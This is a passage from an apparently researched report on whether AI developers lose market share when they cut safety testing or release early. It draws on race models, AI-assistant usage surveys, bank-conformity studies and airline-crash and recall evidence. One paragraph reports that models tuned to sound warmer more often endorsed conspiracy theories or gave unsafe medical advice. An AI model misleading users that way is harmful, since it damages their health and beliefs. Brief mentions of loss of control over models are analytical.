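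The receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback on their choices. Experience might teach buyers to be more suspicious, but AI customers get little relevant experience, because those who trust an untested model usually come to no harm and so learn nothing. Professional buyers can make up for this by asking every supplier for the same document and rejecting those that do not provide it. Ordinary Gemini users had no similar process to make them wonder why Google published no new risk evaluations for the stronger Deep Think in February 2026.

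Simple information can change which AI system people choose. In an experiment in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could hand decisions to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped participants avoid the poor systems, and the gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. It did not change how often people used AI overall. The result implies that a believable label moves customers between developers. But the label described accuracy, which benefits the user directly, so the result may not carry over to labels about how well a system protects other people.

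### Which departures could customers punish?

Bengio and colleagues group AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. The effect on market share depends less on these categories than on who is harmed and whether customers find out. A malfunction, for example, can delete one customer's files or, in the worst case, put a model beyond anyone's control. The last column of the table below shows what the preceding arguments predict, before considering any evidence from AI companies.

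| Harm | Who mainly bears it | Would the customer notice? | Predicted effect on sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code or deleted files | The customer | Usually, and soon | Strong, as with other faults |
| Bad medical or legal advice | The customer | Often late or never | Weak unless someone exposes a pattern |
| Leaked data | The customer and its own clients | Often late, but the cause may become public | Strong once known |
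| Scams and sexual images made without consent | Strangers | Mainly through news reports | Weak unless buyers object on principle or the law intervenes |
| Help with a major cyberattack or biological weapon | Strangers, possibly in great numbers | Only after an attack, if then | Almost none beforehand |
| Loss of control over a model | Potentially everyone | Possibly too late to matter | Almost none beforehand |

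Preventing harm to the user is the part of safety most like ordinary product quality, but users may not notice bad advice. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted models to sound warmer. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. A user could easily prefer the warmer model and never discover that it is less reliable.

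A developer that shortens its reliability tests takes a commercial risk, since its customers will run into the faults it missed. The risk is much smaller for a developer that stops testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. Its customers get the same product, perhaps sooner, and those who never planned an attack have no occasion to discover what the tests would have caught. Publishing less documentation should reduce sales mainly among buyers who ask for it. Releasing a model early should attract customers at first, because they can see its new abilities immediately, and the developer would lose business later only if the model also let them down.

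For the same reason, doing more than peers brings only a limited reward. Extra work on data security can win business if an auditor or other trusted outsider confirms it. But holding back a model that is exceptionally good at hacking, as Anthropic did with Mythos, mostly protects people who aren't paying for it, and customers who want the model can't buy it. If buyers consider only their own narrow interests, this should reduce sales.

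A company choosing a supplier cannot inspect how an AI developer handles its data, but it may reason that managers who are careful about weapons risks are careful about data too. Safety measures that protect strangers would then attract customers who want their own data protected, and public reports of a shortcut would drive them away. This inference is plausible but uncertain, since a developer can be strict about one risk and lax about another.

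If a developer doesn't test whether its model can help someone build weapons, and its market share doesn't change, customers may not have cared, or they may never have known.

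## What do economic models predict for a firm that releases before its rivals?

A developer that cuts testing short should win customers at first by releasing early, but it may not keep them, and they may not be worth the risk. Economists published several models of this choice in 2026. The models' predictions differ largely because they assume different parties bear the losses when an unsafe product fails.

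### Two firms decide when to release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two identical firms that have each developed an AI product. Each firm can release its product now, or test it for one period and then decide whether to release it. A firm with a safe product on the market earns 1 unit of profit per period if it has the market to itself, and half a unit if it shares the market equally. An unsafe product causes an accident in the period it is released, and the firm then withdraws it.

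The outcome depends on five numbers:

- λ is the chance that a firm's product is unsafe.
- L is what an accident costs a firm that has the market to itself. A firm with half the market pays half as much.
- ρ measures how far the two products share the same risks, from 0 (independent) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe).
- δ is the weight of second-period profits relative to first-period profits.
- k is the share of the market that a firm with a safe product keeps if its rival enters one period later.

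Any k above one half is a first-mover advantage, meaning extra share that a firm keeps because it released before its rivals.

Suppose that testing always detects an unsafe product. A firm alone in the market can then expect its first period to bring

E = (1 − λ) − λL.

If E is positive, both firms release at once and would do so even if they could coordinate. If E is negative, the two firms together would earn more by waiting. What may stop them is the gain from going first:

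G = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½).

Here (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ) is the chance that both products are safe. The early firm faces a later competitor only in that case, so it benefits from its extra share, k − ½, only then.

If its rival waits, a firm should release if G is larger than the expected loss, |E|. If its rival releases, G only has to be larger than half that loss, because the two firms share the market and therefore the losses from accidents.

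If λ = 0.2, L = 5, δ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, then E = 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the chance that both products are safe is 0.72. Each firm earns 0.34 if both release immediately and 0.44 if both wait. The table shows what happens if one releases immediately and the other waits.

| Share the early firm keeps (k) | Gain from going first (G) | Profit from releasing alone | Profit from waiting while the rival releases | Outcome |
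|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.216 | 0.456 | 0.224 | Both rush |
| 70% | 0.144 | 0.384 | 0.296 | Either both rush or both wait |
| 60% | 0.072 | 0.312 | 0.368 | Both wait |

When the early firm keeps 80%, a firm does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 0.456 instead of 0.44 if the rival waits, and 0.34 instead of 0.224 if the rival also releases early. Both firms therefore release early and get 0.34 each, although each would get 0.44 if both waited. When the early firm keeps only 60%, a firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does.

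At 70%, as anywhere between about 64% and 78% in this example, each firm does best by copying the other. Choi and colleagues attribute a rush in this range to the fear of missing out, since neither firm would rush if it expected its rival to wait. A norm of testing before release could matter most here, because a firm that breaks the norm loses money if both firms expect it to hold. Below this range the firms would wait even without a norm, and above it the norm would need enforcement.

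The example also shows that a developer could gain market share by releasing early and still earn less profit. When both firms rush, neither gains share, because they still split the market equally. A firm that releases alone gains share even at k = 60%, with an average of 51% of the second-period market, compared with 44% if both wait. (The 44% is below half because in 12% of cases neither product is safe and neither firm sells anything.) Yet its profit falls from 0.44 to 0.312, because it also takes on the whole risk of an early accident.

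Frontier AI developers build their models in similar ways, so their products probably share many risks. Shared risks make a rush more likely, because a firm with a safe product will more often face a rival that also has one. At k = 80%, G rises from 0.192 when the risks are independent to 0.24 when they are identical, and only the second figure exceeds the loss of 0.2. A higher cost of an accident, L, makes a rush less likely. If L were 6, a rush at k = 80% would no longer be certain, and if L were 3, both firms would release immediately. Limits on a firm's liability therefore encourage early release.

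### When it pays to let a rival go first

Real tests miss some dangers, which can reverse the result. If two products have exactly the same risks, one firm's release is a free and perfectly reliable test of the other's product.

Suppose instead that ρ = 1, while λ = 0.2, L = 5 and δ = 1 stay the same. Suppose also that testing catches an unsafe product 80% of the time and that the early firm keeps 60% of the market. If both firms wait, each earns 0.22, since they will sometimes release an unsafe product later. A firm that releases alone earns 0.28, so one firm gains by going first. The other firm then earns 0.32 by waiting but only 0.30 by also releasing early, so it waits and earns more than the leader despite its smaller market share.

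If the risk is slightly higher, with a 22% chance that the products are unsafe, a firm that releases alone earns 0.148, less than the 0.192 it gets when both wait. Both firms therefore wait, each hoping the other will release first and show whether the products are safe, although each would earn 0.23 if they released together. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry".

This result assumes that one period of use reveals whether a product is safe. That is reasonable for faults that show up quickly, such as buggy code or bad answers to common questions, but not for rare disasters, where a follower would learn almost nothing from the leader's clean record and would have less reason to wait. In the model, a firm must also withdraw an unsafe product for good, whereas an AI developer can often patch its product and keep selling it. The model also leaves out differences in price and quality,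 which may matter more to customers than a release date.

### More firms, and credible promises to slow down

In the Choi model, a firm that releases an unsafe product bears the losses from its own accident. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers a disaster that hurts every firm, whoever causes it. In this model, firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster.

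More competition makes this race more dangerous. When more firms divide the same total resources, they put a larger share of the total into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

A hypothetical example shows how that can be rational. Suppose five equal firms are racing to build AGI, which has a 60% chance of being worth 100 to the winner and a 40% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 300. Even the winner can expect a loss of 60, so all five would prefer that nobody built it. But if one firm drops out and the risk stays the same, that firm still expects to lose 120 when a rival builds AGI. If it stays in, its one-in-five chance of winning reduces its expected loss to 108.

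This model contradicts David Sacks's prediction that the more careful companies will lose. In its account of the paper, the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the authors work, says that a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, and that all of them can end up better off. But a public pledge that a company can withdraw, as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, gives rivals little reason to change their plans.

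Other economists expect less from one firm's restraint. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers during the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists. This period lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down part of the way at best, and their response depends on how the commercial prize is divided. These figures come from an illustrative scenario in which racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, so they are useful mainly for comparing policies. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer still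 gains as much from going faster.

Restraint can also last without a binding promise if the firms watch each other and can respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. Suppose their profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced and by 4% if both kept pace with safety research. Both would be better off keeping pace if the yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeded 6%. Racing can persist above that level because each may still be tempted to pull ahead, so, as in the Choi model, there is a middle range in which either behaviour can last. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models, because a firm that cheats can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts. A developer that discloses less than its peers could therefore speed up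 the whole industry even if no customer cares about the missing report.

In all three papers, firms compete for future profit or leadership, not for today's customers. In Gan's model, sales during the race don't count towards the prize. A developer could therefore gain users this year by releasing early and still lose the race.

### Who pays when a chatbot gives bad advice?

Most business customers use AI to serve customers of their own. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyzes a market where one developer supplies an AI model to several competing firms. In one example, travel agencies use the model to answer customers' questions, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer can pay for extra safety training that benefits every agency, and each agency can pay for more that benefits only itself.

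Competition makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. That business is a gain for the agency, but the rivals' losses partly cancel it for the industry as a whole. If there are five agencies, their services are moderately close substitutes, and doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency's chatbot gets about 1.5 times as much safety training as would maximize the agencies' combined profit.

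The developer, by contrast, may invest too little in safety, because the fees it negotiates with the agencies capture only part of what the work is worth to them. If its bargaining power entitles it to half the benefit, it will not spend $600,000 on an improvement worth $1 million to the agencies, because it would get back only $500,000. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for the improvement, but they negotiate separately and have no way to do so. Tsoy finds that the developer invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the token.

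The economic model has only one developer, so customers cannot leave it for a safer rival. It also excludes catastrophes and assumes that the agencies alone bear the cost of accidents. It therefore bears only indirectly on market share. Businesses in crowded markets have a reason to want a more reliable AI model, and a developer that offers one might win them over, but the assumptions give these businesses no reason to pay for protecting third parties.

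### How large is first-mover advantage in AI?

The Choi model's prediction depends on how much of the market an early firm keeps, which nobody has measured directly. Choi and colleagues give several reasons the share could be large. Early users supply data that improves the product, and a developer with a better internal model can use it to build the next one faster. Customers may also find a personalized assistant hard to leave. But the advantage from data may be weak if rivals can get similar data or extra data soon stops helping.

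Consumers try several assistants but tend to settle on one. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. About 86% had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77% had used Gemini, but 58% relied mainly on ChatGPT and 25% on Gemini. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% regularly used different assistants for different tasks.

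Among people who rely mainly on ChatGPT or Gemini, 70% rely on ChatGPT. That share is a poor estimate of k, though if it were accurate, it would put AI in the range where either rushing or waiting can last. It reflects ChatGPT's quality and brand as well as its early release, and Gemini's share reflects the reach of Android. ChatGPT also had a long head start in a new market, while a developer that drops a few weeks of testing today gains only a few weeks on rivals whose products people already know.

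Some users say switching is easy, though their ratings suggest habit matters. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed people recruited mainly from technology forums in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which assistants they used, 82% used at least two. But respondents who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had come to it from a competitor. This could be loyalty to the first product they knew, or people who began elsewhere could have had different tastes from the start.

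An assistant also becomes harder to replace as it collects information about its user. One participant interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) kept using Gemini for hobbies because it already had information about their passion for birds, and giving another model the same information would have taken too much effort. The effort of switching builds up over months of use, so a short head start adds little.

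Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one connection. Use of a new model jumped after its release and levelled off within weeks, even when its maker had not previously been a leading AI company. This suggests that a firm that releases later than its rivals can quickly catch up among software developers.

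Customers do not necessarily switch developers when a new or cheaper model becomes available. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, it mainly replaced Claude 3.5, and Fradkin saw no obvious fall in the use of competing models. Demand for Claude 3.7 also stayed strong even though it cost $3 per million tokens, compared with $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored lower on a programming test. Customers may have seen qualities that the test did not measure, or their coding tools may have worked better with Claude.

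*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service, found frequent turnover among the leading models and the companies that make them. A growing number of firms used several models, but most still concentrated their use on one. A business that pays both OpenAI and Anthropic, as many of Ramp's customers do, may therefore use one much more than the other.

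A model's capabilities at release may matter more than its release date. *State of AI* (2026; unrelated to Sensor Tower's reports), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that most groups of users gradually stopped using a model. The exceptions were some early groups who had a problem that a new model was the first to solve. They built their software around that model and kept using it when newer ones came out.

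On this evidence, a developer loses little by delaying a model that does roughly what its rivals' models already do, but risks more by delaying one that can do something new. This is unfortunate for safety, because new abilities most need testing. The OpenRouter studies probably understate how hard it is to switch models elsewhere, since OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy. A first-mover advantage could therefore be larger among companies that have built one supplier's model deeply into their systems.

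### What would show which model is right?

The models make different predictions about how developers and their customers behave, and release records could help to tell them apart.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms rush to be first (Choi and colleagues) | A developer that releases shortly before an equally good rival still has well over half of their combined customers a year later, and developers shorten tests when a rival is about to launch | Shares even out within months, and test schedules ignore rivals' launch dates |
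| Firms wait to learn from a rival (Choi and colleagues) | A developer with a finished product holds it until a similar one has been in use without trouble | Followers launch as soon as they are ready, however the first release went |
| A credible promise slows rivals (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | Rivals test for longer after one developer binds itself to a slower pace | Rivals keep to their schedules or speed up |
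| Competing business users invest heavily in safety, while their supplier invests too little (Tsoy) | Firms in crowded markets spend more on making the same chatbot safe, and would jointly pay for work that the developer leaves undone | Firms in crowded markets cut safety spending to lower their prices, or the developer already does all the work they would pay for |

Launch dates alone cannot show whether developers are rushing, because two that release in the same week may simply have finished at the same time. An analyst would also need to know how long each had planned to test and whether it cut the tests short, but companies seldom disclose this. The prediction about promises is even harder to check, because doing so requires a developer that has bound itself through a contract or a law, and the best-known pledges so far have been voluntary.

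## Do firms in other industries do better by conforming or by being different?

The models of early release assume that a firm follows a norm only when doing so is profitable. They omit the possibility that customers, regulators and investors distrust a company simply because it behaves unlike its peers. Management researchers have studied that distrust for decades, mostly in banking. In a test across 155 industries, the results for fewer than half supported many researchers' expectation that firms moderately similar to their peers would do best.

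### Less competition or more acceptance

Suppose five banks in a town all specialise in home loans. Each must cut its rates to win borrowers, while a sixth bank that lends to farmers has no competitors, so being different protects its profits. But regulators may inspect the unusual bank more closely, and savers may wonder whether it is sound. Researchers use "legitimacy" to mean the acceptance an organisation earns by behaving as people expect.

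Legitimacy means being seen as acceptable, while reputation depends on how a firm compares with its rivals. *An Examination of Differences Between Organizational Legitimacy and Organizational Reputation* (Deephouse and Carter, 2005) studied both in American commercial banks. Similarity to other banks improved a bank's legitimacy, but the effect on its reputation depended on how good that reputation already was. An AI developer that follows the safety norms might likewise become an acceptable supplier without becoming anyone's first choice. If a hospital considers five developers acceptable, it will choose among them on price or performance.

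### Deephouse's banks

The case for moderate similarity comes from two earlier studies of commercial banks. In *Does Isomorphism Legitimate?*, Deephouse (1996) found that banks with more typical strategies (greater "isomorphism") had more approval from regulators and the media, even after he accounted for their age, size and financial performance.

Deephouse (1999), in *To be different, or to be the same?*, followed banks over time to see how their similarity to other banks affected their financial performance. He described each bank's strategy by how it divided its assets among 11 categories, such as commercial loans, property loans, cash and securities. Moderately similar banks performed better than very similar or very different ones. He called this strategic balance and concluded that firms should be "as different as legitimately possible".

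Miller and Eden adapted his measure in *Local Density and Foreign Subsidiary Performance*. For each category of assets, they take the gap between a bank's percentage and the local average, ignore whether it is positive or negative, and divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how much local banks vary. They then add up the results. If local banks hold an average of 30% of their assets in commercial loans, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a bank that holds either 15% or 45% scores 1.5 for that category.

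A score like this doesn't distinguish firms that do more than their peers from firms that do less. Suppose frontier developers test a model for six weeks on average, with a standard deviation of two weeks. A developer that tests for two weeks and one that tests for ten would both score 2. Strategic balance then predicts the same result for both, although the first could reach customers eight weeks sooner.

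### The test across 155 industries

One study of banks is weak evidence about other industries, and later studies gave mixed results. *Strategic similarity and firm performance* (Gong, 2017) repeated Deephouse's test in 155 manufacturing industries in China. The data supported strategic balance in 69 of them, or 44.5%.

The tests found support for the idea that moderate similarity pays in far more industries than chance would explain. If each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, chance alone would account for about eight. But the tests found no support in 86 industries, so an executive who knows nothing else about an industry has no good reason to expect moderate similarity to pay there. Some of the 86 may have had too few firms to reveal a real effect, and a failed test does not show that the opposite strategy works.

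Gong found that moderate similarity did not help in industries with little competition or in those with several strategic groups (clusters of firms that compete in different ways). The journal version, *Strategic similarity and firm performance* (2021), used two statistical methods and concluded that Deephouse's result could be replicated only in some contexts. According to the research summary in *To be different or to be the same* (Domínguez, Orcos and Palomas, 2022), fierce competition, uncertainty and plentiful room for growth all made the pattern stronger.

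Those conditions have conflicting implications for AI. Frontier developers compete fiercely in a fast-growing and uncertain market, which favours moderate similarity. But they also fall into two groups, with some selling access to models that they keep on their own computers and others releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer halfway between the two might not seem typical of either group.

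The benefits of conforming may also depend on the country. Martynov (2022) studied a large panel of firms from developed and emerging economies between 2000 and 2014. Firms close to their industry's average strategy did better where market-supporting institutions were well developed, while firms that deviated did better where those institutions were weak. The Chinese results might therefore understate the benefits of conforming in the United States or Europe.

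### Why some studies find the opposite

In several studies, moderately different firms did worst. One of these studies, Cennamo and Santalo (2013), measured market share directly. According to a summary by Domínguez and colleagues, it found that moderately distinctive platforms had the lowest share. Platforms that were very similar to their rivals or very different from them had larger shares.

*How optimal is distinctiveness?* offers an explanation for these contradictory findings. Being different reduces both competition and acceptance, and the relative strength of the two effects determines the shape of the curve. The invented figures below show how both shapes can arise. Each number is a change in profit compared with a firm that copies its rivals exactly.

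| | Moderately different | Very different |
|---|---|---|
| Market A: gain from less competition | +4 | +5 |
| Market A: loss of acceptance | −1 | −8 |
| **Market A: total** | **+3** | **−3** |
| Market B: gain from less competition | +1 | +8 |
| Market B: loss of acceptance | −4 | −5 |
| **Market B: total** | **−3** | **+3** |

In one kind of market, customers tolerate a small difference but abandon a firm that seems strange. In another, a slightly different firm puts customers off and still has to compete with its rivals, while a very different firm has a niche to itself. Nobody has measured which kind the AI market resembles.

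How a company charges can also change the pattern. Van Angeren and colleagues (2022), again as reported by Domínguez and colleagues, found that moderately distinctive free apps did worst in Apple's App Store. But among apps that published a privacy statement and offered a free version with paid extras, moderately distinctive ones did best. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all combine free use with paid plans, so on this evidence a moderate difference might suit them. However, the study looked at how distinctive the products were, not at any safety testing behind them.

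In the American market for console video games, new entrants that conformed sold more in the early stages of a product category, but moderate differentiation became important for sales later. If AI assistants follow the same pattern, a newcomer will gain less from imitating established developers as the market matures.

### Newcomers, foreigners and small firms

Foreign banks especially need acceptance, because local customers and officials may distrust them. Miller and Eden studied 83 foreign-owned banks in 12 American metropolitan areas from 1995 to 1998. They measured performance by return on assets, a year's profit divided by a bank's assets.

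The value of conformity depended on how many banks competed locally. In areas with very few banks, foreign banks that closely resembled local ones had a predicted return 0.4 percentage points higher than those that did not, but in areas with very many banks it was 0.6 points lower. These differences are large, since the average foreign bank's return was only 0.9%, but they apply to extreme cases. In areas only somewhat more or less crowded than average, conformity had no statistically significant effect.

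The number of firms is a poor guide to competition in AI. The market has only a handful of frontier developers, much like a town with few banks, but customers can switch between developers far more easily than most people can move a mortgage.

These comparisons can mislead when firms choose to conform because they expect to benefit. Salomon and Wu, in *Does Imitation Reduce the Liability of Foreignness?*, tried to correct for this with data on 80 foreign banks operating in the United States between 1978 and 2006. They modelled which banks chose to imitate local ones, then compared each bank's performance with an estimate of how it would have done if it had made the opposite choice. Banks from countries whose laws, politics, economies and cultures were very different from those of the United States gained from imitation, but the gain faded with experience in the American market.

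The same problem affects any comparison of AI developers. Suppose a company with a loyal user base cuts its testing because it knows its customers will stay. It will keep its market share, but a company with less loyal customers might lose share if it did the same.

Firms that gain acceptance by conforming do not always make more money. Salomon and Wu cite research in which Portuguese banks copied their competitors' branch locations without becoming more profitable. In another study they cite, companies that adopted fashionable management techniques gained a better reputation but did not necessarily perform better.

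The effect of conforming can also depend on which firms a company resembles. In a second study, Gong found that foreign manufacturers in China did best when they were similar to local firms and only moderately similar to other foreign firms. Domínguez and colleagues compared small Spanish banks with one another and with the industry leader, BBVA, between 2000 and 2006. They reasoned that small banks provoke each other when they become too alike, while the leader has little reason to retaliate against a small bank that imitates it. The effect of similarity differed between the two comparisons and also depended on whether the banks operated in the same places.

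This makes the norm less clear for a small AI developer than for a large one. If most small developers publish brief safety reports and the leader publishes long ones, a small developer with a brief report conforms to its peers but departs from the leader's practice. Based on Gong's result and that of Salomon and Wu, a Chinese developer that starts selling to European businesses would gain most by following the practices of suppliers those businesses already know.

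### Firms that experts ignore

Buyers often rely on critics to tell them which products are worth considering. *The Categorical Imperative* (Zuckerman, 1999) examined this in the American stock market from 1985 to 1994, where the critics are securities analysts, most of whom specialise in an industry. A company that does not fit neatly into an industry may get no coverage from that industry's analysts, which leaves investors unsure how to judge the company. Zuckerman found that the less coverage a company had from its own industry's analysts, the lower its share price was compared with what one would otherwise expect.

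Zuckerman's (1999) finding of a penalty for firms that are hard to classify is weaker than its influence suggests. Goldfarb and Yan (2021), in *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) categorical imperative*, failed to reproduce two of the three sets of results they tested. Using data Zuckerman shared, they traced the discrepancy to a coding error in the original study and to differences between analyst datasets. The penalty may exist, but its size is uncertain.

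The closest parallel in AI is a developer that professional buyers drop because its safety documents omit information they ask every supplier for. Consumers do not screen products this way, since they would recognize ChatGPT as an AI assistant even if its test results were missing.

### Who can afford to be different?

*Middle-Status Conformity* (Phillips and Zuckerman, 2001) argues that middle-status firms conform most. Status is a firm's standing in the eyes of others, which need not match its size. A high-status firm is confident that clients will accept it whatever it does. A low-status firm has little hope of acceptance, so it loses little by breaking the rules. A middle-status firm could be accepted or rejected, so it has the most reason to conform.

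They tested this in two markets. Among Silicon Valley law firms, the unconventional act was announcing a family law practice, which could put off corporate clients. Among securities analysts, it was telling investors to sell a company's shares. In both markets, those in the middle were the least likely to do it. Other motives can discourage criticism too, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2001) names profit as one reason analysts seldom report bad news.

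The study shows which firms break a norm, but not how many customers they lose as a result. If firms in the middle conform because they correctly expect to suffer most, a challenger should lose more business than a leader for the same departure. But they may be overestimating the danger, in which case a challenger that broke the norm would lose little business.

Even leading firms are not free to depart from every norm. Phillips, Turco and Zuckerman, in *Betrayal as Market Barrier*, studied prestigious corporate law firms in Boston. Family law and representing injured people in lawsuits were both low-status work. The firms could take on family law, but their corporate clients strongly disapproved if they represented injured people, because that often means suing companies and the clients saw it as a betrayal.

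An AI developer's customers could make the same distinction. Training a model on their confidential documents after promising not to would set the developer against them in a way that not testing whether a model could help with biological weapons does not. High status might offer little protection to a developer that broke such a promise.

### What carries over to AI

Most of these studies measure profit, share price or approval, all of which can rise while a firm's market share falls. For example, a bank can increase its profit but lose market share by leaving a crowded business for a small, profitable one. The results on platforms and console games are more relevant to this report's question, but they concern differences between products rather than departures from safety or release norms.

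A bigger obstacle to applying these findings to AI developers is that having a different strategy is not like having different safety practices. A bank that lends to farmers avoids competing with banks that lend to homebuyers. A developer that drops a safety test still sells the same kind of assistant to the same people, so it risks losing acceptance without facing any less competition. It may still benefit from saving money or releasing sooner, but those benefits don't come from being different.

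Deephouse's advice to be as different as legitimately possible favours doing more than one's peers over doing less, provided that customers can see the difference and still get the product. A developer can advertise its extra testing and face less competition for buyers who want a cautious supplier, and regulators are unlikely to object. Industry safety codes offer a more direct test, since their members differ in safety itself.

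The predictions below are inferences from other industries, and they apply only to departures that become known. American banks report their assets to federal regulators, so anyone can see which ones are unusual, but AI developers reveal much less about how they test. The predictions also leave out any advantage from releasing early.

| Developer | Does less than its peers | Does more than its peers |
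|---|---|---|
| Leader | Loses little, unless customers feel betrayed | Keeps its acceptance and gains little, since most buyers already consider it |
| Challenger | Loses most, because large customers could still reject it | Gains if buyers notice and value the difference, but loses if they find it too hard to work with |
| Newcomer | Loses little among buyers who ignore the norm, but cannot win those who require it | Gains little until buyers accept it as a normal supplier |

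The evidence is least clear for newcomers. Phillips and Zuckerman's theory implies that outsiders can ignore norms with little penalty, while the research on foreign banks suggests that outsiders often gain by conforming. Both could be true for different customers. A new developer that sells an entertainment app to teenagers has little to gain from a long safety report, but one that wants contracts with banks may need such a report to get a meeting.

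A company can also hold different positions in different markets. OpenAI is far ahead among consumers, but in October 2026 slightly fewer of Ramp's business customers paid OpenAI than paid Anthropic. If market share is a rough guide to status, the same shortcut could lose OpenAI almost no share among people who use ChatGPT at home but noticeably more among companies choosing between it and Anthropic.

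## Did firms in other industries lose customers after safety failures?

After a plane crash or a product recall, customers learn something about a company's safety that they could not have learned by using its products, so this is when they should be most likely to stop buying from it. Economists have measured how customers respond in several industries. Airlines lost few passengers, if any. In the car industry, a fraud committed by Volkswagen led BMW and Mercedes-Benz to lose about a third of a year's American sales.

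A safety failure is different from falling below safety norms, because an airline's crash record, for example, depends on luck as well as care. Failures change market shares only if customers blame some firms more than others.

### Passengers and plane crashes

Insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs after an accident, but not the loss of passengers who switch to other airlines. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, tested the argument that fear of losing passengers keeps airlines safe by comparing demand after accidents with the demand they would otherwise have expected. They found little or no effect before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of one after more recent crashes. Passengers who ignore a crash may be acting reasonably, since a single rare failure is weak evidence about which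 airline is safer. Shareholders did lose money, but the amount was small compared with the accident's total cost to society.

Share prices give a clearer picture of who gains and who loses. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, studied airlines that had not crashed. They measured how far each one's markets overlapped with those of the airline that had, then estimated a relationship of this form:

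change in a rival's share price = *a* + *b* × overlap

Here *a* is the effect on an airline that does not compete with the one that crashed, so a negative *a* means investors expect people to fly less. A positive *b* means they expect passengers to switch to direct competitors. If *a* were −1% and *b* were 4%, an airline with no overlap would lose 1% of its value, one with 25% overlap would keep the same value, and one with 50% overlap would gain 1%. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both effects.

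In one study, the airline that crashed lost 2.7% of its value between the day of the crash and two days later, according to a summary in a student thesis by Havelaar. Havelaar also describes an earlier study of 49 crashes, which found a 1.2% loss on the day of the crash and no significant reaction in the days that followed.

Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rival airlines' share prices rose after accidents with few deaths and fell after large disasters. If AI customers behave as these investors expected passengers to, a developer would lose market share after a minor failure, while a catastrophe would hurt the whole industry and might change market shares much less.

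### Recalls of cars and drugs

Most research on recalls also relies on share prices. A share price reflects everything investors expect a recall to cost, including repairs, lawsuits and new regulation as well as lost sales, so a large fall is only indirect evidence that customers left.

The best-known result comes from a 1985 study of drug and car recalls by Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman. *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988) reports that in major car recalls, the company's value fell by nearly seven times the direct cost of the recall. A loss that large would give carmakers a strong reason to build safer cars. Jarrell and Peltzman found that competing carmakers lost value too.

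Three years later, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly reanalyzed the same car recalls. Some recalls were so close together that the fall in a stock after one could have distorted the estimate for another. After they reclassified the data and removed the overlaps, 29 of the original 63 recalls remained. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018) reports that the average loss over the 11 trading days around a recall shrank from 2.48% to 0.31%, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Only one of the 29 recalls had a significant effect on the carmaker, and there was no significant effect on competitors.

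Stephan's own study, an undergraduate thesis, also found no average effect across 201 recalls of at least 250,000 cars each between 1980 and 2016. Recalls had become so common by then that investors may have allowed for them in advance.

Marcus and Bromiley found that carmakers' share prices fell in the two days around a recall, but almost none of the fall remained after ten days. Much of the effect came from Chrysler, which was close to bankruptcy, and from two periods in the 1970s when the government was tightening safety law or appointing officials who favoured consumers. This suggests that investors worried about regulators at least as much as about car buyers.

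Two studies from the early 1980s looked at car sales directly, and Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009) summarise them in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*. Demand fell for the recalled model and for similar-sized cars from other makers, but not for the recalling company's other cars. Buyers seem to have become wary of a type of car more than of a company. A rival that sold only that type could have lost a larger part of its sales than the company that made the faulty car.

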